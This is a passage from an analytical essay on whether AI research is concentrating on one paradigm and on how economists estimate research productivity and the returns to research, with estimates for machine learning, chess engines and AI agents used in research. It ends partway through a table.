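The argument that Lu and colleagues build on these results has three premises and a conclusion:

- A breakthrough draws researchers towards itself.
- As they concentrate on it, fewer other ideas stay in use.
- The next breakthrough must combine ideas that the current paradigm has not absorbed.
- Therefore, the stronger a breakthrough is, the sooner the field exhausts its ideas.

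Their data cast doubt on the link between breakthroughs and concentration. The Gini coefficient for keywords did not change after AlexNet, yet they report that the idea population fell below its ceiling in that period. If exhaustion came without measurable concentration, something else must have caused it. The transformer is then the only completed case in which a breakthrough, concentration and exhaustion occurred together, which is not enough to show that stronger breakthroughs exhaust a field faster.

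Funding and computing power for AI also grew rapidly after 2017, and they could have attracted researchers regardless of the supply of ideas. Lu and colleagues respond with a comparison from structural biology, where new terms rose and fell after two breakthroughs. Academic instrument builders developed the first, cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. The second was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The microscopy case shows that the pattern does not require corporate sponsorship. But we would expect a burst of new terms followed by a decline from any successful method as its vocabulary settles. Lu and colleagues also think AlphaFold revived ideas that had almost gone dormant, which counts against their argument because it suggests that a breakthrough can increase variety as well as reduce it.

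The number of papers published in a field may do more than breakthroughs to concentrate attention on a few of them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. They argue that readers who can't keep up with a large field fall back on famous works, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to build a following. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Across all fields, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year when more papers are published. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next, where 1 means an identical order, rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers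 a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

Deep learning took over AI even though AI was among the ten largest fields in that study, and we might expect a field that large to be stuck. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls the argument plausible but names deep learning as an exception, because individual researchers can easily check whether such a tool works. Size also doesn't fully explain the recent narrowing, since computer science grew for decades before 2017 without its keywords becoming more concentrated.

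A fixed canon may not be a sign of stagnation. Chu and Evans point out that the same article has topped the citation ranking in molecular biology since 1982, a period in which the field has advanced considerably. The article describes a method for measuring protein. Machine learning also has methods papers that stay highly cited, such as the one that introduced the Adam training algorithm. The *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* raises the possibility that young fields explore until they find a fruitful canon, which then allows them to grow. If so, concentration would be an ordinary part of normal science.

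Concentration also may not reduce variety. A fast-growing field can concentrate on one approach and still publish more papers outside it than before, just as the number of highly disruptive papers need not fall when their share does. People who move into AI may bring ideas with them. Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career, but they find that the probability of moving peaks almost 32 years after a researcher's first publication. People with that much experience in another area are unlikely to make AI research more uniform.

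Lu and colleagues suggest that peer review may nevertheless narrow what gets published. Reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, though the mix of conferences in the sample also changed. They also simulated a rule, now used by several conferences, that requires people who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, five prolific scientists out of 100 came to dominate the reviewing, and accepted papers clustered around their tastes. But the simulated reviewers penalised a mismatch with their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as a fall in quality, which nearly guarantees this result. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a prediction.

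The premise that successors are built from variety has better support. Neural networks survived for decades as a minority interest, and deep learning could not have taken over if everyone had abandoned them. The variety need not come from within computer science, though. Fang and Evans, in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, classify each citation of a paper by what else the citing authors cite:

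- It is foundational if they cite more of the paper's descendants than of its references.
- It is an extension if they cite more of its references than of its descendants.
- It is a generalisation if they cite neither, which suggests that they borrowed the paper as a self-contained component.

"Attention Is All You Need" makes a foundational citation of LSTM, because it discusses LSTM alongside later work that built on it. Its citation of layer normalisation is a generalisation, because it uses the technique as a ready-made part.

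Across science, the average share of foundational citations fell from 5.9 per cent in 1950 to 2.5 per cent in 1990, and then only to 2.2 per cent by 2024. Generalisations rose from 21.8 per cent in 1991 to 38.2 per cent in 2024. It is uncertain when the upturn began, because the date moves from about 1990 to about 2010 when Fang and Evans include papers with no recorded references. Wu and colleagues count Fang and Evans's study as evidence of decline, but Fang and Evans see a shift from breakthroughs within fields towards tools, datasets and reviews that people in many fields can use.

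If that is right, a field can import much of what it needs, and the depletion argument is somewhat weaker. James Evans is an author of all three studies, and the one by Lu and colleagues measures variety only within computer science. It is hard to say how much AI imports. In *Sci-Reasoning*, Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) used a language model to classify 3,819 prominent machine learning papers from 2023 to 2025, and it classified 18.0 per cent as relying mainly on ideas from other fields. Hardly any of those papers founded a paradigm, so they are weak evidence about what founding one takes.

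Lu and colleagues may be right that the variety of ideas left for a successor paradigm matters more than concentration itself, but their data can't yet show that too little variety is left.

### One paradigm outside, several inside

Evidence from within AI is more useful for deciding whether researchers are exploiting one paradigm or moving through a succession of them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Papers with a language-model keyword numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, or about 19 per cent of that year's total. Research on older language tasks, such as identifying what a pronoun refers to, levelled off or declined. Specialists in language processing published about 4 per cent of their papers at general machine learning conferences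 in 2015 and 31 per cent in 2025, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026). Communities that once had their own problems and methods seem to be merging.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Paper Espresso* that AI research is broadening. They examined 13,388 papers that were popular on the website Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026, and measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over more topics. Entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. But a language model invented the topic labels, so the measure could count one topic twice under different names, and readers may vote for papers because they are unusual. After merging similar labels, Du and colleagues found that five topics covered 56 per cent of the papers.

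Their data are better evidence of turnover in methods. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned training on human feedback. By early 2025, about 65 per cent mentioned GRPO, an algorithm for training models to reason. Papers on image generation also moved from an older network design to the transformer.

Across the whole field, the evidence favours the exploitation hypothesis for the years since 2012, because researchers gathered around deep learning and have not dispersed. The support is only moderate, since crowding follows any breakthrough and thirteen years is a short time for a paradigm of that size. Among training methods, the rapid turnover favours succession.

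Architectures fall in between. The transformer replaced recurrent networks and then spread into image generation, which looks like one change of architecture followed by years of exploitation. Its possible successors include state space models, which avoid comparing every word in a text with every other. They were the subject of 3 papers at the five conferences in 2023 and 42 in 2025, out of 19,800.

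## Research productivity and what it can reveal about paradigms

A field may concentrate on one approach because it keeps producing results or because nobody has found a better one. Counts of papers and keywords cannot distinguish these cases because they don't measure what the research achieves. Research productivity accounts for achievement by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, their research productivity is 0.02 percentage points per researcher. If it later takes 200 researchers to raise yields at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

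Research productivity should fall while researchers exploit one paradigm and recover when a new one arrives, so estimates of it might reveal the history of a field's paradigms. Most published estimates fall over several decades. Such a long decline can occur because good ideas are running out, as many people conclude, or because each new paradigm is harder to find than the last.

### The idea production function

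The usual idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of estimating the other three terms, which are constants:

- α sets the overall scale, and depends on the units of A and S.
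- λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises it by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort buys. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference to the growth rate.

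Paul Romer's 1990 growth model set λ to 1 and β to 0, so growth was proportional to the number of researchers. That does not fit the American record. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) reports that the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but growth in output per person slowed from about 2.5 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to about 1.4 per cent since 2000.

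If β is above zero, steady growth requires ever more effort. Suppose that the technology grows at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_S. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too, so S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times g_S and the second at β times g_A, which gives

λ g_S = β g_A, or g_A = (λ/β) g_S = r g_S

The ratio r measures the returns to research. If r is 0.5, effort that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains growth of 2 per cent in the technology. The technology tends towards this rate because if A grows any faster, A^β grows faster than S^λ and progress slows. A single, permanent doubling of effort therefore speeds up progress only for a while. The technology eventually becomes 2^r times as advanced as it would have been, but grows no faster than before. The ratio also helps determine whether AI systems that did their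 own research could make progress accelerate by itself.

### Chips, crops and the wider economy

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared growth with research effort in several industries, in individual firms and in the American economy as a whole. It measured effort by the effective number of researchers, which is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a scientist. In an example from Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, had 1,000 effective researchers. If it spent $80 million in 2000, when they earned $80,000, it still had 1,000. This number is higher than the actual headcount because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

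Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in the industry has fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

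These declines look alike until we estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort.

| | Growth of the technology | Growth of effort | Final research productivity, as a share of the initial figure | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% a year | 18-fold, or about 7% a year | 1/18 | About 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold, or about 4.5% to 8% a year | 1/6 to 1/24 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

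Research productivity fell about as much for some crops as it did for chips. But doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies chip density by about three million, while crop yields less than doubled. Chip research got harder very slowly relative to how much chips improved. A large fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence that a technology is near its limits, unless we also know how much the technology has improved.

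### New product lines

Research on each technology might become steadily less productive while total research productivity stays constant, if people keep inventing new technologies. Clancy describes Guzey and Rischel's version of this objection, in which people invent cars instead of breeding faster horses. The objection is close to the succession hypothesis, and Bloom and colleagues looked for measures broad enough to test it.

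Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in medicine by years of life saved. Medicine has moved through several kinds of treatment, including antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, so this measure should include the gains from switching between them. They used clinical trials and scientific articles to measure research effort, and found that saving a year of life took more and more of both. They also examined firms' sales, employment, sales per employee and market value, reasoning that a company seeking profit will invent a new kind of product if that pays better than improving an old one. The same proportional growth in these measures also took more research over time. Research productivity fell across the whole economy too, where the figures include new products of every kind.

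These tests make it unlikely that new product lines have fully offset the decline. The firm data are the weakest of the three, because new paradigms often come from newcomers. If a start-up takes an industry's customers, the established firms will have poor sales relative to their research even though the industry is advancing quickly.

The choice of case studies may also have favoured technologies that improved along a single line. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they left out the falling price of light because they could not work out how to count all the relevant research. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. Their decision was reasonable, but it excluded a technology in which one approach repeatedly replaced another.

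### One series from two histories

Even a perfectly measured decline in research productivity would not show whether progress came from new paradigms or from exploiting one. Suppose an observer records research effort and growth every nine years. Effort doubles each time, while the technology keeps growing by 8 per cent a year, enough to double it in nine years.

| Year | Effort | Growth | Research productivity | Level of the technology |
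|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 9 | 200 | 8% | 0.04 | 2 |
| 18 | 400 | 8% | 0.02 | 4 |

These figures could come from researchers gradually exhausting a single paradigm. If λ and β are both 1 and α is 0.08, growth is 8 per cent in year 0 (0.08 × 100 / 1), year 9 (0.08 × 200 / 2) and year 18 (0.08 × 400 / 4). Each doubling of the technology halves what a researcher adds to the growth rate, but research effort also doubles, so growth stays at 8 per cent.

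In the other history, each period has a new paradigm, which doubles the technology over nine years and then yields no further improvement. Researchers achieve as much in a paradigm's ninth year as in its first, but each new paradigm takes twice as much effort to find and develop as the one before.

The idea production function fits both histories perfectly, with an r of 1, even though the exploitation hypothesis is true of the first and the succession hypothesis is true of the second. β measures how fast a paradigm runs out in the first history and how fast the effort needed for each new paradigm grows in the second. A fourth observation, with effort at 800 and growth still at 8 per cent, would fit either history equally well.

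If effort stopped growing, progress in the first history would slow down smoothly. In the second, progress would stop when the current paradigm was finished and resume at full speed once researchers had found another. Finding it would take about twice as long as before. A forecaster who knew only r could not tell which of these to expect.

Fitting the equation to real data is harder still. Erdil and colleagues note that it has three unknown constants, so it needs growth and effort figures for at least three periods, and more if the data are noisy. When technology and effort both grow steadily, researchers can estimate r from the figures, but not λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues also report that an equation with λ set to zero, which means effort has no effect, often fits about as well as one that includes the measured effort.

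### Proportional and absolute progress

Some critics reject the definition of research productivity itself. Clancy gives the example of American corn, whose yield rose from roughly 100 to 150 bushels per acre between 1980 and 2008, a fairly steady gain of 1.5 bushels a year, while agricultural research stayed about constant. As the yield rose, that gain shrank from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, even though about the same amount of research kept adding about the same number of bushels each year.

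Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages because economists want to explain exponential growth in living standards, which in their models requires exponential growth in technology. That is a good reason for economists to use percentages, but it does not make a constant gain in bushels a sign of exhaustion. In the idea production function, constant absolute progress from constant effort corresponds to a β of 1. Whether ideas are getting harder to find can therefore depend on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts.

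This helps with the most prominent challenge to Bloom and colleagues, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). They linked patents to almost all American private-sector employers and found that patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level between 1977 and 2016. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on. Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, which they define as patents that broke with earlier ones and influenced later ones. Relative to spending, breakthroughs surged and then collapsed, but still ended the period higher than they began.

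Both teams could be right. Suppose that 100 researchers add 100 patents a year to a stock of 1,000, and that 200 researchers later add 200 a year to a stock of 2,000. Each researcher still produces one patent a year, but it now takes twice as many researchers to make the stock grow by 10 per cent, so research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense has halved. A 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar over four decades would keep that measure constant only if the stock of patents had grown by half in that time, and it surely grew by much more. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock.

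They also found that a 10 per cent increase in a firm's R&D spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 per cent more in the 2010s. This counts against the idea that extra research has become less useful, though they caution that the estimates are not causal. They then looked for a decline in patenting that changes in research effort could not explain, and found a clear one in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis. One of those two used the most obvious measures, patent grants and R&D spending, so the evidence that research has not become less productive is less uniform than the count suggests.

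The output measure can be uncertain even when everyone agrees on its units. Total factor productivity, the usual measure for a whole economy, is the growth in output that economists cannot attribute to more labour or capital. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of productivity growth in China from 1978. One is 3.6 per cent a year and the other is near zero, largely because they use different figures for national output. In chips, Clancy reports Kressel's objection that transistor density does not measure other progress, such as better energy efficiency.

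### Researchers' ability and duplicated work

Research productivity may also fall because people who enter research as it expands may be less suited to it than those already there, so that doubling the number of researchers does not double the available talent. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this, since less able people tend to earn less. But Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that the correction may be inadequate. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the decline is temporary because it comes from workers moving into research.

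Duplication lowers research productivity without making ideas scarcer. In the series above, effort rose fourfold and research productivity fell to a quarter. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, quadrupling effort only doubles its effect. Duplication then halves research productivity and the advance of the technology halves it again, so β is 0.5 and the ratio r is still 1. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of published estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. If those findings are right, duplication may explain more of the decline in research productivity than a shortage of ideas does.

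A more serious problem for studying paradigms is deciding whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that the input to computer chess could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The choice matters most in a new field, where a narrow count starts from a small base and grows much faster than a broad one. Suppose a technology's performance doubles while its specialists increase from 10 to 100, within a wider field that grows from 1,000 to 1,090. Dividing the logarithm of the performance ratio by the logarithm of the ratio of researchers gives an r of 0.3 with the narrow count and 8 with the broad one. Since a new paradigm usually starts with few researchers, a narrow count can make it look nearly exhausted when it is only beginning to grow quickly.

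### Markets and institutions

*Asterisk* argues that markets are at fault. Productivity depends on people adopting inventions as well as making them. If farmers didn't buy better seeds, crop yields could stagnate even as researchers kept breeding them. The essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. This account fits the results of Fort and colleagues, who found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken over time, but growth from factors common to all firms declined. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

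The argument is plausible for national productivity but weaker for Moore's law. Transistor density reflects what manufacturers can build, so poor adoption by customers is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold rise in the research needed. A more credible explanation, suggested by the blog Nintil, is that some companies may have become worse at research. Nintil also notes that Intel's spending has a large effect on the estimates for chips. However, Bloom and colleagues' main figure is near the middle of the range they calculated, so Intel alone does not determine the result.

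Ritter distinguishes two claims that people often merge. The first is that science is slowing down, meaning that a given amount of money or labour produces less growth. The second is that ideas are getting harder to find, which is one possible explanation for the slowdown. He thinks Bloom and colleagues mainly established the first. Ideas might be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or because they must learn more before they can contribute. But badly run universities and funding agencies could also cause the slowdown. Clancy lists other possible institutional causes, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies doing less basic research and the use of citations to judge scientists.

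In a third possible history, the explanation is institutional: paradigms are as easy to find and improve as ever, but by year 18 researchers spend three quarters of their time on paperwork. Useful effort is then still 100, and growth is still 8 per cent. The recorded figures would be identical to those in the two histories above, although the supply of ideas had not changed.

### Data that could separate the two cases

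More frequent measurements would help, because averages over many years can hide a fall in research productivity within each paradigm and a recovery at the start of the next. Erdil and colleagues show a jump in the progress of Stockfish, a chess program developed by volunteers. The computing power it needed to reach a given standard fell gradually from 2013, then dropped suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues recommend models that allow for such jumps, since smooth models can give biased estimates. A jump alone would not be enough to identify a new paradigm, but here we know which method changed.

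Researchers would also need to measure the effort spent improving the current paradigm separately from the effort spent looking for another, including searches that failed. If one paradigm is running out, each unit of effort spent improving it should achieve less. If new paradigms are getting harder to find, each successful search should take more effort, while improvements within a paradigm stay about as easy as before. Both could happen together, and total effort alone would not show how much each contributed.

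Some economists have begun to separate new fields from progress within them. Fort and colleagues link the surge in breakthrough patents to personal computers and the internet, and its later decline to the maturing of those fields. They also cite Fieler and Lee, who identify bursts of ideas by the appearance of new patent classes, and Teng, who found that drug researchers were discovering new functional groups of molecules more slowly but compensating by combining known ones. Teng's result is especially useful here because a count of new drugs alone would not have shown either trend.

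Tracking the old paradigm after its replacement arrives would also help explain the change. If progress on it had already slowed despite continued effort, exhaustion is a likely reason. If it was still improving quickly, researchers switched because the new paradigm was better. Often this comparison is impossible, because researchers leave and the old approach stops improving for lack of work.

Even with all of these data, someone would have to decide which effort and which gains belong to which paradigm. Stockfish's developers relied on decades of earlier research that made neural networks practical, so counting only their own work would greatly understate the effort behind the new approach. The jump in 2020 was a change of paradigm for Stockfish, but neural networks were already the dominant approach in AI as a whole.

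## Estimates of research productivity in machine learning

Machine learning as a whole has no public record of improvements and the tests behind them like the one Stockfish's developers keep, so researchers have to estimate the field's research productivity from a combination of benchmark scores, publications, staff numbers and rough figures for computing power. The estimates differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things as effort and as progress.

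### Early work on benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation was an early attempt to estimate research productivity in machine learning. It compared progress on 93 benchmarks with research input inferred from publications. Publications show who worked on a problem but little about how much computing power they used. This gap became more serious as researchers trained larger networks.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, added computing power as an input. They collected 151 image classification and object detection models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated from each paper how much computing power the model had used. To measure the human input, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications. The network condensed the authors' track records into a single number that predicted a paper's citations and the standing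 of the journal or conference that published it.

Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas the technology in an idea production function can grow without limit. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore converted accuracy (P) into a level of technology (A):

A = P / (1 − P)

A rise in accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent increases A by 22 per cent, from 1 to 1.22, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent increases it by 111 per cent, from 9 to 19. They measured each model's growth relative to the typical performance of the baseline models in papers of the time.

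When the two tasks were combined, doubling computing power was associated with 11 to 13 per cent faster progress, and doubling human input with 21 to 23 per cent faster progress. Across all versions of the analysis, the results imply that a profit-seeking laboratory should spend 29 to 44 per cent of its research budget on computing. Equipment accounts for 3 to 20 per cent of the budget in most other American science and engineering.

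Some of this dependence on computing may have little to do with research. A larger network usually scores better even if its design is old, and the computing power used to train the model is also the measure of effort here. A team that only exploited an existing paradigm, by training a bigger version of a known design, would therefore appear to have produced an idea.

Besiroglu and colleagues also give no value for r, the returns to research, because they did not estimate how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. For their economic projections, they took a figure from earlier literature. They added a time trend to some versions of their model and found that gains from given inputs grew over the decade in image classification but showed no clear trend in object detection. This is slight evidence against the idea that deep learning was running out of improvements, though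 the same trend would appear if researchers compared their models with increasingly outdated baselines.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, covered a much longer period with coarser data. Their inputs were the total stock of computing power in the United States (K) and the number of people in computing occupations (L). They compared these with papers, patents, chess ratings, two kinds of benchmark and an index of their own that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. Their model is

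Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is the output and A is a constant for each kind of output. The 0.2 comes from the accounts of American research organisations, which spend about 80 per cent of the value they add on pay, and was not fitted to the data on AI. Computing power doubled about every two years, so on its own it should have doubled output every ten years (0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1 doubling). Papers and patents did double about every ten years. AI winters, when funding and interest fell, did not stand out.

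The model fits progress itself less well. The benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. The combined index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so it partly measures how many tests people have written. The model treats the yearly number of papers, which is a rate of production, like a chess rating, which is a level that researchers have reached. Because A is constant, the model cannot show ideas becoming harder to find. It also gives no value for r.

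A cruder approach is to look for signs that researchers must learn more before they can contribute. The average AI paper has more authors and more references than it did in the 1980s, which is consistent with this. But reference lists have grown across science for other reasons, and teams may be larger because academics feel pressure to put their names on more papers. These counts also don't measure progress, so they can't show whether the same amount of research now achieves less.

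### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software in their 2024 survey. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured effort by the number of people who had published on deep learning for vision. Since they had only one average growth rate, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. That one observation narrowed the range for r from between 0.03 and 37.5 to between 0.82 and 2.42. They warn that with so little data nobody can check whether the equation fits, and that the estimate depends on the starting assumptions.

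The data on Stockfish were far better, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that volunteers' computers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 when they fitted the whole series with a model that allowed for jumps.

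Newer work counts laboratory staff instead of published authors and measures efficiency in inference, which means running a finished model, instead of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of efficiency, giving the most weight to the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined estimate is that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The paper also cites estimates that staff numbers at OpenAI and other leading laboratories have grown 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of about 1.1.

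| Estimate | Progress | Effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 | Published authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed, 2015–2019 | Published authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Efficiency, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 |
| Growth rates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly inference efficiency | Laboratory staff | About 1.1 |

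In models of this kind, AI systems that did all the research themselves could make progress accelerate only if r is above 1. The data do not show whether it is. Halving every nine months is a 2.5-fold gain each year, so the vision estimate and the newest one are based on almost the same rate of progress. They give different values of r because the number of vision authors grew only about 1.9-fold a year.

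Forecasters have had little evidence on how strongly research spending speeds up software progress. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, for example, starts from the value of 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for effort in the chess engine Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for the difference between spending money and adding labour, and uses the result, 0.14, as its central estimate for AI software in general.

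### How the choice of inputs and outputs changes r

The choice of how to treat computing power affects the estimate most, because computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Suppose the efficiency of AI software rises eightfold while the number of researchers doubles and the computing power they use for experiments rises 32-fold. We can combine the two inputs by raising each to a power that reflects its importance and multiplying the results. With exponents of 0.65 for researchers and 0.35 for computing power, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.65 × 32^0.35, or about 5.3. The value of r is then log 8 / log 5.3, or 1.25.

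| What counts as effort | Growth in effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2-fold | 3.0 |
| Researchers 0.8, computing 0.2 | 3.5-fold | 1.7 |
| Researchers 0.65, computing 0.35 | 5.3-fold | 1.25 |
| Computing only | 32-fold | 0.6 |

Douglas and Verstyuk used a weight of 0.2, and 0.35 lies within the range that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The research is the same across the rows, yet r falls from 3 to well below 1.

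Estimates of how much computing power has grown as a research input depend on how large experiments must be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If so, the relevant input is the computing power available for research divided by the power needed to train a leading model. If both rose 32-fold in the example, a laboratory could run no more of these experiments than before. With the 0.65 weighting, effort would have grown only 1.6-fold, and r would be 4.6.

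The choice of research inputs matters less for some questions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, treating computing power for experiments as the only research input. On that assumption, halving the growth in computing power halves the growth in task length. In a rough calculation that also counts researchers, the growth in task length falls by about 45 per cent.

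Better statistics won't easily reveal the right weights, because both inputs have grown steeply since 2012, making it hard to separate their contributions. In a similar case from Erdil and colleagues, American productivity and the number of American researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of effort from that of past progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a related objection to existing estimates of r. Software improved while computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from the extra computing power or required it.

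On the output side, benchmarks saturate when most models score close to the maximum, so progress seems to stop even if the technology is still improving. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues used corrects for this by giving more weight to gains near the maximum, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5 per cent of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95 per cent, and the formula will show no further growth.

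Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance avoids the ceiling, because the compute needed to reach a given score can keep falling. But it misses abilities that no earlier system had with any amount of compute, which are often what people mean by a breakthrough. Training and inference efficiency can also improve at different rates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for inference.

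Lags between effort and results matter most when a field changes suddenly. If effort and technology grow steadily, a delay of two years leaves r unchanged, because both growth rates are the same in every year. But if researchers crowd into a field after a breakthrough and their work takes two years to improve performance, effort rises before progress does. Research productivity then seems to fall sharply and recover, even though nobody's work has become less useful. Rapid progress may also attract researchers. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this effect in the Stockfish data because they found nothing that had changed the amount of effort without also affecting progress in some other way.

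Unpublished work has become a larger problem since the early studies. In 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues could reasonably assume that researchers drew on a common stock of knowledge, since even secretive companies were fairly open about AI. Leading laboratories now share much less, so a count of published authors misses many of the people responsible for progress. Staff counts include these people, but they also include employees who do no research, and they can cover different organisations from the ones whose progress is being measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its main efficiency estimate from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but takes one of its two staff estimates from OpenAI, whose leading models are closed.

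### Agents as research effort

Headcount is also a poor measure of effort because AI agents, which can carry out a task over many steps by writing and running code, now do part of the research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the figures in a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In March, agents completed 23 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46 per cent without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so its staff may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

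In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the median at just over $600 in mid-August, so use roughly quadrupled in about two months. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Yearly staff counts would not show any of this growth.

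How much research effort the agents add depends on how we value their work. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, 100 researchers would supply the effort of 670. But agents fail at many tasks, and OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, that answer means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so 100 people with agents are worth about 167.

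These valuations can reverse a conclusion about research productivity. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers sped up by the same amount without hiring anyone, and its agents were as useful as OpenAI's.

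| How to count effort | Effort | Research productivity, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 100 | 1.9 times as high |
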